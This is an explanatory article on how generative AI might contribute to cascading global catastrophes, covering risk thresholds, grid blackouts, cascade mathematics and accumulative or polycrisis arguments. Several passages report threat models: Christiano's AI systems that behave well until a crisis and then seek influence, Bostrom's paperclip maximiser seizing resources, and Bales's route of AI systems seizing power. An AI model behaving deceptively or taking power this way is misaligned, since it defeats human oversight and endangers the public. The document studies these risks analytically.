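# Cascading global catastrophe from generative AI: what the phrase means and which mechanisms could trigger it

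## What "cascading global catastrophe from generative AI" means

A cascading global catastrophe from generative AI would be a disaster in which the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT helps cause a series of failures, each leading to the next, until the damage reaches much of the world. For example, corrupted software might close a port, which might leave factories without parts and cause shortages in countries that never used the software. No such disaster has happened. The idea combines two older fields of study, one on how breakdowns spread through power grids, banks and supply chains, and the other on disasters large enough to threaten all of humanity.

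The phrase does not appear to come from a single document. It combines established terms from engineering, finance, disaster policy and philosophy, so writers often use the same word to mean different things.

### Generative AI and AI agents

Generative AI produces text, code, images or actions from patterns learned in data. The best-known kind is the large language model, which *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) describes as a generative system that produces text, commonly in response to text from a human user. *AI Horizon Scanning* (Cortês, Liddle and colleagues, 2024), a white paper by members of a working group at the engineering association IEEE, says that developers can convert many other kinds of material into the same units as text and process them in the same way.

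An AI agent is a generative AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, software or other agents. A chatbot and an agent may run on the same model, but an error in a chatbot's answer does harm only when a person or program acts on it, whereas an agent with access to a payment system can make a mistaken payment itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) therefore treats autonomy as a property of the whole deployment rather than of the model. It adds that a model with no tools can still have large effects if enough people or programs follow its output unchecked.

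### Cascades

A cascade is a chain of failures in which each failure causes others or makes them more likely. Complexity theorists study how damage to a few components of one network can do outsized harm to connected networks. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), AI is especially exposed to such effects because it relies on foundation models, large models that companies adapt to many uses. In the paper's hypothetical example, AI systems control the water supply that cools data centres, and the data centres in turn run AI systems. A malfunction or an attack at the waterworks could then disable services with no visible connection to water. If the waterworks also needed those data centres to run its controls, the two would be interdependent.

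Connection alone does not produce a cascade. Spare capacity, alternative suppliers and emergency procedures can all stop one if they still work under the conditions that caused the first failure. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that anyone who proposes a cascade has to explain what carries the harm and why the barriers would fail. One barrier that recurs in the literature is the circuit breaker, a rule or device that stops spread by cutting a connection or halting activity, as a stock exchange does when it suspends trading. The literature also often refers to resilience, which is a system's ability to keep its essential functions, or regain them quickly, after a shock.

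Some very large failures are only partly cascades, or not cascades at all. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers around the world, and staff had to restart each one by hand. The outage was a common-cause failure, because the computers failed together from one shared faulty part and did not infect one another. Cortês and colleagues acknowledge that AI did not cause it, but they ask whether an outage of that size could be unrelated to the wide deployment of new AI models. They offer no evidence of a connection. The incident is better evidence that one supplier's mistake can reach most of the world within hours.

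### Early statements of the idea

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an early version in *What failure looks like* (2019), an online essay published more than three years before ChatGPT. Christiano imagined a society that has handed so much work to automated systems that it could not recover from what he called a "correlated automation failure". It starts with a local shock, perhaps a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems respond badly, and their errors enlarge the disturbance. This pushes other systems into situations unlike those in their training, so they start to fail too, and frightened people then make matters worse.

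Christiano's argument has a further premise that a cascade does not require. He expected that training might produce systems that seek influence, behave well while it is to their advantage, and stop once a crisis changes their incentives. He thought this separated the scenario from an ordinary accident, since the influence-seeking systems would still be there afterwards and people could probably not get rid of them. He was reasoning about the future without data, and he remarked in the essay that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely.

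Cortês and colleagues explicitly linked the worry to generative AI. Their worst case is a failure of automated systems that breaks supply chains so badly that the structures supporting organised society could rupture. They credit earlier warnings to a March 2023 talk by the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin and to a January 2024 seminar by Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols. Cerf gave the modest example of people being locked out of their accounts, especially online banking, when login checks fail. The white paper does not describe the many steps that would lead from such lockouts to the rupture of society.

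### How large a global catastrophe is

The usual threshold for a global catastrophe is the death of 10 per cent of humanity, which today means more than 800 million people. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing note from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, uses this figure in its definition of global catastrophic risk. The definition covers events that could overwhelm the combined ability of governments and companies to control them, and that could kill at least a tenth of the world's population or alter humanity's future course, but from which recovery is possible.

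The note describes the 10 per cent threshold as arbitrary, a shorthand researchers in the field have adopted for the scale they have in mind. Other researchers have proposed a threshold of at least 25 per cent, or more than two billion people, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food within years or decades. The higher threshold is meant to separate unprecedented disasters from those humanity has already lived through.

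Stauffer and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 killed 6 to 20 million people, around 0.1 per cent of the world's population, and that a global catastrophe would have to be at least 100 times larger. That ratio fits the lower part of their range. At 20 million deaths, the 10 per cent threshold is still about 40 times higher.

Critics object that the definition sets no time limit for counting deaths. In a cascade, people may die of hunger or in hospitals without power long after the first failure, so the death toll depends on when counting stops.

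AI companies have used "catastrophe" for much smaller events. According to *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024), the 2023 safety policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as its example. Eight thousand deaths would fit that description, whereas the 10 per cent threshold is a hundred thousand times higher. A company and a risk researcher who agree on the facts can therefore still disagree about the chance of an "AI catastrophe" because they define the term differently.

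### Catastrophic, existential and systemic risk

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a worldwide collapse that cannot be reversed. What sets it apart from global catastrophic risk is permanence. Sienicki and Sienicki count a third permanent outcome, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose for good any meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. They express the relation between catastrophe and permanent loss in a formula. Let C be an AI-driven catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, let E be any of the permanent outcomes, and let Q be the probability that humanity avoids all of them once C has happened. Then

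P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

Someone who thinks a catastrophe is fairly likely but recovery is almost certain, so that Q is close to 1, should see little existential risk from that route. The last term covers permanent losses that happen without a disaster, such as a gradual surrender of control. The formula doesn't give values for these quantities, but it shows why anyone arguing that a terrible cascade caused by AI could lead to extinction must also explain why the survivors could not rebuild.

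Systemic risk, in its original financial sense, is the risk that a whole system stops working, not just one part of it. For example, a panic that stops banks from lending to one another endangers the economy, while a run on one bank is a problem for its depositors. The European Union's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, uses the term differently. *Article 3* limits it to risks that arise from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", the chain of firms that build on a model and pass on its products.

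A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform many distinct tasks, and its capabilities are "high-impact" if they match or exceed those of the most advanced such models. Read literally, the definition excludes a weak older model built into thousands of products, even though its failure could spread widely. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026) amended other definitions in the article but left this one unchanged.

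The European term is much broader than the financial one in one respect. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) applied it to 86 academic works and found 13 categories of risk, among them discrimination, environmental harm, loss of control and warfare. The paper recorded these risks without judging whether any were plausible. Many of the harms build up slowly and involve no chain of failures. For example, a hiring model that disadvantages the same group in every country can count as a systemic risk even if no system fails. Whether slow harms could weaken a society until it collapses suddenly is a separate hypothesis. The Act's explanatory text does mention a "chain reaction", but the scale there is "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", and the Act sets no threshold near a tenth of humanity.

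### Where AI stands among the world's hazards

Disaster specialists divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm. Exposure is the presence of people, buildings and other assets where the hazard can reach them, and vulnerability is how susceptible they are to harm from it. Suppose an AI system writes a defective update for hospital software. The defect is the hazard, the hospitals that install the update are exposed, and those without paper records or a spare system are vulnerable. A defect that is a nuisance in one country could therefore be deadly in another where more hospitals install the update and lack these backups.

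Stauffer and colleagues used this scheme to ask which hazards could grow into global or existential catastrophes. They reviewed the literature, held two online consultations with experts, and surveyed specialists from groups with ties to the UN office about the 302 hazards in its catalogue, drawing on 254 responses. The measure was agreement. All 26 specialists who gave a view on international armed conflict thought it could escalate, while opinion on flash floods split 38 to 39. The authors dropped any hazard with fewer than five responses and kept the ten with the highest agreement:

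- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms
- nuclear agents and nuclear winter, radiation agents, infrastructure disruption, and hazards from internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict and the environmental damage it causes

The result records expert opinion, in some cases from about two dozen people, and does not estimate likelihood. The list includes both algal blooms and nuclear winter, and its order is not meant as a ranking.

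They then looked for traits shared by the dangerous hazards. These hazards tend to grow exponentially, propagate themselves, strike several continents at once, and set off rapid and deadly effects across many sectors. They overwhelm the services that would normally respond and erode the trust that governments need to act together. Some of their effects on economies and societies are irreversible. The other shared traits are deep uncertainty, shared responsibility between governments, roots in technology, and novelty, often as a by-product of development. These traits come from hazards that had already been selected, so the list describes that group well but cannot independently show that a new technology belongs in it.

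AI was not among the 302 hazards. Respondents named it, along with climate change, as missing from the catalogue, and the note treats it as a "transformative process" that could create or magnify other hazards and the exposures and vulnerabilities around them. For instance, AI might help someone engineer a deadlier pathogen, or it might inadvertently raise tension between states. The note also calls AI an existential risk in its own right, but with far less explanation. UNDRR has since revised the catalogue, and its *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025) contain 281 hazards and a new section on the multi-hazard context. The cyber hazards in PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025) include malware, phishing and supply chain attacks, but AI is not named among them.

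### Trigger, carrier and amplifier

AI could act as a trigger, a carrier or an amplifier in a cascade. A trigger starts the cascade, as when an agent managing a power network sends a wrong command and blacks out a region. A carrier spreads the failure. For example, one model invents a figure, a second copies it into a report, and a third orders supplies based on that report. An amplifier worsens a disaster that began elsewhere. A natural epidemic, for instance, might kill more people because AI-written falsehoods persuade them to refuse treatment.

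AI can play more than one role in the same event. In Christiano's scenario, the first shock may have nothing to do with AI, but AI then both carries the failure and amplifies it. Distinguishing these roles matters in practice because better testing of a model might prevent a triggering error but would do little about an epidemic that is already under way.

### What would count

An event must meet three conditions to fit the full phrase. The first is that generative AI must help cause it. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted only devastation that a model directly caused and that would not otherwise have occurred. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* criticises that wording for leaving out indirect causes, such as AI-enhanced cyberwarfare that leads to infrastructure failures in several countries. Most cascades would be indirect in this way. A more workable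 test is whether, without AI's contribution, the disaster would not have happened or would have stayed well below the threshold. This test includes disasters in which AI acted as a carrier or amplifier, and excludes those in which it merely happened to be in use.

The harm must also spread through linked systems. If a single weapon killed all its victims at once, the result could be a global catastrophe with AI among its causes, but it would not be a cascade. A common-cause failure, in which several systems break down for the same reason, qualifies only if those breakdowns cause others.

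Finally, the total harm must reach a stated threshold, normally 10 per cent of humanity, and anyone using a lower figure should state it. COVID-19 spread through linked systems but does not meet the other two conditions. A worldwide banking freeze that began with AI trading agents would meet the first two conditions, and would meet the third only if enough people died as a result.

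## How one failure leads to many

Harm can spread through linked systems in several ways. In a power grid, a failed line shifts its load onto neighbouring lines. A disease spreads from one person to another. When two networks depend on each other, a failure in one can cause failures in the other. People call all of these cascades, and they sometimes also use the word for common-cause failure, in which several parts fail from a shared cause and nothing spreads between them. The differences matter because isolating the affected part slows an epidemic but can make a blackout worse.

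### Shifted load: the North American blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity, some of them for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start to the utility FirstEnergy in northern Ohio. The alarms in the company's control room stopped working at 14:14, and nobody there realised for over an hour. At 15:05 a high-voltage line touched a tree and switched off, and the power it had been carrying moved at once to other lines. A second line failed at 15:32 and a third at 15:41, also after touching trees. The load then fell on a network of smaller lines, which overheated, sagged and began to fail. Their failures shifted power back onto the Sammis-Star line, a major route from eastern Ohio, which switched off just before 16:06 while carrying more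 than 120 per cent of its rated load.

The failures up to that moment had taken an hour, but the ones that followed took seven minutes and shut down more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants. Protective devices called relays spread much of the failure. A relay disconnects a line when it detects high current and low voltage, which normally indicate a short circuit. Overloaded lines produced the same readings that afternoon, so relays disconnected lines that had no fault, and each disconnection pushed more load onto the remaining lines.

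According to the Task Force, cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line failed could have averted the blackout. That is about 2.4 per cent of the 61,800 megawatts the blackout affected. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for shedding load, and its operators did not try to shed load manually. The cascade ended partly because the disturbance weakened with distance and denser high-voltage networks absorbed it. It also ended partly because the failures split the north-east from the rest of the eastern grid. The split protected the states to the south and west, but the north-east had too little generation to meet its own demand, and much of it went dark.

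### Contagion

An epidemic spreads differently from a power failure because a pathogen multiplies. Someone who passes on influenza still has it and can infect another person the next day, whereas a failed power line's load shifts to other lines only once. Isolating a patient therefore removes a source of infection without making anyone else more likely to fall ill, but disconnecting an overloaded line leaves the lines around it with more to carry.

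An infection can also spread while its host still functions. A person who feels well enough to travel may infect more people than one who is too ill to leave home, and a computer worm can spread from a machine only while that machine is running.

Diseases spread more easily when people have more contacts. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) describes a simple model in which everyone has roughly the same number of contacts. In this model, a disease can spread widely once the ratio of its transmission rate to its recovery rate exceeds one divided by the average number of contacts. If people double their contacts, a disease half as transmissible can spread widely.

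### Interdependence and the Italian blackout of 2003

Power stations need communication networks to control them, and communication networks need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) presents a mathematical model of this mutual dependence, using two networks of linked points called nodes. Each node is paired with exactly one node in the other network. It works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network.

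The calculation starts by removing some nodes at random from the power network. The communication nodes paired with them stop working, which cuts other communication nodes off from that network's main cluster. The power stations that relied on those nodes then stop too, which fragments the power network further. Failures keep passing between the two networks until nothing more fails.

A random network whose nodes have k links on average keeps its main cluster as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive the initial removal. For two interdependent networks, the threshold rises to 2.4554/k. With an average of four links per node, a single network loses its main cluster only after 75 per cent of its nodes are removed, while the coupled pair collapses after one network loses about 39 per cent. The pair also collapses suddenly, whereas a single network's main cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing.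 Nearly a third of the pair's nodes still work at the threshold, but slightly more initial damage leaves almost none working.

This result depends on what share of the nodes in each network rely on the other. A 2010 review by Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, also called *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, discusses cases in which some nodes can work without a partner in the other network, as a server with emergency power can. The collapse was abrupt when 80 per cent of the nodes in each network depended on the other, but gradual, much as in a single network, when only 10 per cent did.

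Buldyrev and colleagues illustrated their model with the blackout that hit Italy on 28 September 2003, and a decade later *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) still cited it as a case of power and communication failures accelerating each other. Accounts of the blackout describe something closer to shifted load. UCTE, the association of continental European grid operators, said in its statement *After the Italian nation-wide black-out on 28 September 2003* that a tree fell on a line in Switzerland and a second Swiss line failed 20 minutes later. All the lines linking Italy to the rest of Europe then switched off almost immediately. According to Berizzi's *The Italian 2003 blackout* (2004), Italy lost all its imported power, the frequency of its grid fell, and the automatic system for shedding demand did not cut enough to restore the balance.

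Communication failures did play a part, but apparently a later one. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) notes that they reportedly hampered efforts to restore power, which prolonged the blackout rather than spreading it. The well-known map of the Italian cascade uses the real locations of power stations and servers but assumes that each server depended on the nearest station. Havlin and colleagues call it a "cartoon of a typical cascade". *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) applied a different analysis to Italy's networks and found them robust to total failure, although parts were very vulnerable.

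Korkali and colleagues also tested whether tying a power grid more closely to its communication network makes it weaker. They simulated a grid based on Poland's, in which a control centre could use the network to reduce overloads during a cascade. Closer coupling made the grid more fragile only in the most pessimistic version, where a power node failed as soon as its communication node did. With perfect backup batteries, closer coupling made the grid steadily more robust. It also helped, though less, when the batteries became less reliable as the local power cut grew worse. These are simulations as well, but they include the flow of electricity and the work of operators, which Buldyrev's model leaves out. They suggest that mutual dependence can spread failures, but that the danger depends mostly on whether each system can run for a while without the other.

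### Common-cause failure

The first three high-voltage lines to fail in Ohio went down within 36 minutes. The main cause was that FirstEnergy had let trees grow into the space beneath all three. The lines were carrying 44, 88 and 93 per cent of their emergency limits when they failed. Extra load from the earlier failures may have made the later lines hotter, so that they sagged more, but the Task Force found that this was at most part of the explanation.

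When failures share a cause, risk estimates that treat them as independent can be far too low. Suppose each of three power lines has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a billion. If untrimmed trees bring down all three together on one day in 1,000, that loss is a million times more likely, even though each line's own chance of failing is the same.

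The remedy also differs. Trimming the trees would have prevented the failures in Ohio, and routing one line through open country might have too. During the CrowdStrike outage, disconnecting the affected computers from one another would not have helped, because the fault did not pass between them. One test is whether the parts would still have failed if every link between them had been cut beforehand. If so, they had a common cause.

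Large accidents often combine the patterns. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) reviewed a series of blackouts and found that a trivial event, such as contact with a tree, repeatedly coincided with other problems, such as equipment that was already out of service. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes a framework that separates "simultaneous stresses" from a "ramifying cascade" and treats the two as processes that can interact.

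### The branching ratio

The branching ratio, R, is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. One initial failure causes R others on average, each of those causes R more, and so on. The expected total, including the first, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), as long as R is below 1.

At R = 0.8, one initial failure leads on average to 5 failures in total, and at R = 0.95 it leads to 20. Raising R by less than a fifth quadruples the number of failures, which is one reason to worry about a slow loss of spare capacity that causes no trouble at first. The total is also proportional to the number of initial failures. If a common-cause fault disables 1,000 machines at once and the failures then spread at R = 0.8, the total is about 5,000, so an event can be very large even if R stays below 1.

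Above 1 the sum has no limit, but an individual chain can still die out by luck. How often it does so depends on how the number of further failures varies around its average. The usual assumption is a Poisson distribution, which describes the number of events when there are many independent opportunities for one and each is unlikely. At R = 1.2, about 30 per cent of failures then cause no others at all. Let q be the probability that a chain eventually dies out. If the first failure causes n others, all n of the chains they start must die out too, which has probability qⁿ. Averaging over the Poisson distribution gives

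q = e^(−R(1 − q)).

For R = 1.2, about 69 per cent of chains die out and 31 per cent grow until something stops them. A record in which every chain died out is therefore hard to interpret, because even with R at 1.2 there is a 15 per cent chance that five chains in a row will die out.

The average alone can mislead even more when a few failures cause most of the others. Suppose nine failures in ten cause nothing and the tenth causes twelve others. R is still 1.2, but now only about 3 per cent of chains take off. Someone watching such a system would see 20 chains in a row fail to take off about half the time.

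All of this rests on several assumptions. Each failure must cause others independently and with the same probabilities, there must always be intact parts left to fail, and R must stay the same throughout. Real networks break every one of them:

- **Intact parts run out.** If R starts at 1.2 and failures strike at random, it drops below 1 once a sixth of the parts have failed, because too many of the would-be victims are already down.
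- **R can also rise.** In August 2003 each lost line left the others more heavily loaded, and the rate of failure climbed steeply in the last few minutes.
- **The next failure may be far away.** Korkali and colleagues point out that electricity reroutes along every parallel path at once, so successive failures in the western United States blackout of 1996 were often hundreds of miles apart. Tracing links from neighbour to neighbour would miss them.
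- **Failures can combine.** A part that would survive the loss of one neighbour may not survive the loss of three.

R is still useful, but only for describing one stage of one cascade. Measuring it during the quiet first hour in Ohio would have revealed little about the seven minutes that followed.

### Thresholds, and why connections work both ways

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002), the sociologist Duncan Watts proposed a model in which each node in a network switches from "off" to "on" once a certain fraction of its neighbours have switched. Watts had in mind people deciding whether to adopt a new product or join a riot, and noted that the model belongs to a broader class that includes failures in power networks. Depositors who join a bank run once enough others are withdrawing their money follow a similar rule.

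Because the threshold is a fraction of a node's neighbours, a single neighbour can more easily switch a node that has few of them. With a threshold of 0.18, one switched neighbour is enough to switch a node with five neighbours (20 per cent) but not a node with six (about 17 per cent). Watts calls nodes that a single neighbour can switch "vulnerable" and the others "stable". A small shock can start a large cascade only if the vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that runs through the whole network.

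Watts's condition for such a cluster amounts to saying that the branching ratio among vulnerable nodes must exceed 1. Let z be the average number of neighbours, p(k) the share of nodes that have k neighbours, and v(k) the share of those that are vulnerable. Then

R = (1/z) × the sum over all k of k(k − 1) × v(k) × p(k).

A node with k neighbours can pass the change on to k − 1 others, since one of its links leads back to where the change came from. Extra neighbours therefore give a node more ways to spread the change but make it less likely to be vulnerable. With a threshold of 0.18 on a random network, the formula gives an R of about 0.8 when nodes have an average of 0.8 neighbours, 1.9 with three, 1.3 with five, and 0.9 with six. Sparse networks are safe because they have too few links for a cascade to spread, and dense ones are safe from most small shocks because each node has enough unchanged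 neighbours to keep it from changing.

Near the dense end of the dangerous range, almost all shocks meet stable nodes and die out. Very occasionally, one lands in or beside the cluster of vulnerable nodes and spreads through it. Many stable nodes then have several switched neighbours instead of one, so they switch too, and the links that had been absorbing shocks now carry the cascade to nearly every node. Watts simulated 1,000 shocks to networks of 1,000 nodes with an average of 6.14 neighbours each. Only one shock, which nothing had distinguished in advance from the others, set off a global cascade, and it spread through the whole system. The formula puts R slightly below 1 at that average, but it is exact only for an infinite network.

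Differences among nodes can make a network more or less stable. Networks whose nodes had widely differing thresholds were less stable because some nodes switched very easily. Networks in which a few nodes had far more links than the rest were more stable under random shocks, but a shock aimed at one of those hubs was more likely to spread.

The model's main lesson is that adding connections can have opposite effects in different systems. More contacts help a disease spread, but in a threshold network extra connections can block a cascade or, less often, enlarge one. Watts had no data on the sizes of real cascades to check the predictions against. Korkali and colleagues later compared a version of the model with their simulated power grid on five types of network. The order of the networks by robustness was nearly the same in both, but they also found substantial differences and warn against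 drawing conclusions about real grids from the simpler model.

### Why speed matters

A failed part can cause other failures only until someone repairs or isolates it. In simple cases, R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, is therefore the rate at which a failure causes others multiplied by how long it lasts. Suppose a computer infected with a worm infects another every ten hours on average, and technicians clean each machine after eight hours. R is 0.8, and the outbreak dies away. If a new version of the worm spreads ten times faster and cleaning still takes eight hours, R becomes 8. To bring R back to 0.8, the technicians would have to clean each machine within 48 minutes.

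Speed also matters when R stays the same. Suppose R is 1.2 and people need an hour to understand what is happening and stop it. If each round of failures takes five minutes, the last round before they act contains about 9 failures on average. If each round takes one minute, it contains about 56,000, provided enough intact parts remain to keep R at 1.2.

In both blackouts of 2003, people had some time to act before the failures spread too fast for anyone to intervene. Operators in Ohio had an hour, but without working alarms they did not know they needed to act. Before the Italian blackout, according to the Swiss federal energy office (SFOE), the Swiss network co-ordinator asked the Italian operator to reduce its excess load by around 300 megawatts, but the response was too slow. The Task Force describes a cascade as something that human intervention cannot stop once it has started.

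Automatic protection acts fast enough, but it can spread a failure if it responds to the wrong conditions. The relays that spread the North American blackout worked within seconds, using readings from their own lines, and many of them made the overall situation worse. Automatically shedding demand around Cleveland would have been just as quick and would have reduced the load on every line still working. Recovery is slower. The cascade ended within minutes, but parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week afterward.

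### A test for any scenario

Anyone who describes a cascading disaster should be able to say what spreads, along which link, at what R (the average number of further failures each failure causes), and what would stop it. For example, corrupted software might close a port and leave factories without parts. Bad data spreads inside the port, and missed deliveries then spread a shortage to the factories. Because the two stages work differently, they need separate estimates of R.

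Suppose the closure stops ten factories directly, and each stopped factory stops 0.3 others on average (R = 0.3). About 14 factories stop in all before the chain ends. Spare stock, other ports and clerks who can clear cargo on paper would lower that number, if they still worked during the emergency. If 500 ports used the same software and closed together, the same figures would give about 7,000 stopped factories. R would probably rise too, because factories could no longer get parts through another port.

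## Slow weakening before a sudden collapse

A society can lose spare capacity for years without any visible failure, then collapse under a shock it would once have absorbed. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that AI could cause a catastrophe in this way. Kasirzadeh calls this accumulative risk and contrasts it with decisive risk, in which very advanced AI causes a catastrophe through one abrupt event.

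The best-known example of decisive risk is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone tells an AI, one far more capable than any human, to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over computers, factories and power supplies to make more paperclips, and each gain makes it harder to stop. This can end in disaster even if society wasn't already fragile.

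Accumulative risk comes from many ordinary AI systems that each do limited harm but together wear down society's resilience. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a major total.

### The argument and its worked scenario

Kasirzadeh does not number the steps, but the argument needs five premises:

1. AI does harm in several social systems, such as the economy, politics and defence.
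2. These harms make one another worse.
3. Damage builds up faster than society repairs it.
4. There is a threshold beyond which decline feeds on itself.
5. Once society is near that threshold, an ordinary shock can push it over.

To count as an existential risk, the resulting collapse must also be permanent.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the argument with a scenario set in 2040 called "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, AI-made fakes have polluted public information so badly that rational debate is almost impossible. Criminals have hijacked household devices and combined them into networks that can attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Both democracies and dictatorships watch their citizens constantly, and people censor themselves.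 Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. These figures are part of the fictional scenario and are not forecasts.

An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents and leaves billions of people without electricity. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI-driven manipulation had already made unstable, and the losses lead to protests and riots. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start making more serious errors. Governments are too busy with their own crises to work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

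Some of these links are much clearer than others. The blackouts plainly disrupt markets, but the engineered pathogens play no part once the collapse begins. The rights abuses reappear only in a closing list of causes, without leading to any particular event, and the surveillance does not reappear.

The trigger, a simultaneous attack on three continents, would be an emergency even for a healthy society, so the scenario doesn't show how much of the disaster comes from the slow weakening. A better test would use a shock the world has already survived. Arnscheidt and colleagues give the example of the container ship *Ever Given*, which blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 and cost billions of dollars in lost trade, a loss the world economy absorbed. A convincing accumulative scenario would explain what AI must change before a similar accident could start a collapse.

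### Polycrisis and how harms combine

Researchers use the word polycrisis for several crises that worsen one another. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the "causal entanglement of global crises" in ways that significantly worsen humanity's prospects (quoted by Arnscheidt and colleagues). In the paper's model, slow stresses destabilise a system and a trigger then pushes it into crisis, much as in Kasirzadeh's argument.

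The philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, traces a path from overlapping AI harms to existential catastrophe. The model is conceptual and contains no estimates of probability. It makes three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, the harms will interact, and the result will be large enough to cause or constitute a catastrophe. If H stands for the amount of harm, interaction between harms A and B means that

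H(A and B together) > H(A alone) + H(B alone).

Suppose a cyberattack alone would do 10 units of harm and a disinformation campaign alone would do 5. They interact if together they do 30, perhaps because the disinformation leads people to ignore genuine instructions about where to find clean water.

Bales's main explanation for such interactions is that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Responding to repeated attacks uses up money and staff, as COVID-19 did in Britain, where hospitals had little spare capacity at the peaks. Rich people can buy protection from many harms, so those with the most power may have the least reason to act. Disinformation can stop people from agreeing on what the problem is.

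These mechanisms make the second premise credible, but Bales deliberately looks only at how things could go wrong. AI might also strengthen cyber defences or help detect false stories. *Artificial Intelligence in the polycrisis* analyses 14 self-reinforcing dynamics and concludes that AI intensifies some problems but could also counteract them. The overall effect could therefore be harmful or beneficial, and Bales claims only that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study.

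Bales describes three routes from polycrisis to catastrophe. A few people, companies or states might gain lasting control over everyone else. Institutions might hand so many decisions to AI that humans lose control of society. Or AI systems might seize power, which would be easier if society were divided and had already given them much of that power. None of these routes requires essential services to collapse. Bales mentions the route closest to a cascading catastrophe only in a footnote, which suggests that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to a pandemic or nuclear war.

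### Erosion of public trust

Loss of trust is the part of the argument that depends most directly on generative AI, which can produce false articles, recordings and pictures cheaply and in large numbers. Some people will believe the fakes, and others may stop believing genuine material because they know fakes are common. A forged recording of a health minister might fool very few listeners but give many more a reason to ignore the minister's next real warning. Kasirzadeh expects the same problem in private life, as people lose confidence that a message from a friend or relative is real.

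The evidence for the early steps is better than for the later ones. Bales reviewed research up to February 2025 and concludes that text from language models is roughly as persuasive as text written by people. Researchers had not settled how much more persuasive the text becomes when it is tailored to each reader. Disinformation campaigns had probably done little to change election results by then, though Bales warns that this could change as models improve. The collapse scenario requires AI-made content to reduce trust enough to hamper the response to an emergency, and these findings on persuasion and voting don't show that it has.

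Testing models one at a time is unlikely to settle whether generative AI could cause such a collapse. Banerjee, Blin and colleagues (2026) treat failures of social and political institutions as a separate class of risk from model faults such as unreliability or toxic output. A model could pass every safety test and still help flood a country with plausible falsehoods. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) adds that harm can build up through repeated use even if no single event clearly breaks a rule. The paper presents its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence that such harm occurs in every system.

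### Whether damage outpaces repair

A steady flow of harm does not by itself lead to collapse. Let d be the new damage AI does each year, and let r be the share of existing damage that society repairs each year. If both stay constant, total damage levels off at

D = d/r.

When d is 2 units and r is 20 per cent, damage settles at 10 units. If the collapse threshold is 15, this society can withstand that damage indefinitely, and only a shock that adds at least 5 units will make it collapse.

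Now suppose r falls to 10 per cent. AI does no more harm each year than before, but damage starts rising towards 20. After four years it is about 13.4, so a shock of 1.6 units is enough to push the society over the threshold. In the seventh year the society crosses it without any shock. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the third premise holds only if harm keeps growing or society gets worse at repairing it.

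Bales's four mechanisms might all lower r. Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest that r might also fall because companies and governments gain in the short term by choosing efficiency over resilience. When they adopt complex technology, they often lose the simpler methods and skills it replaced, so they have less to fall back on.

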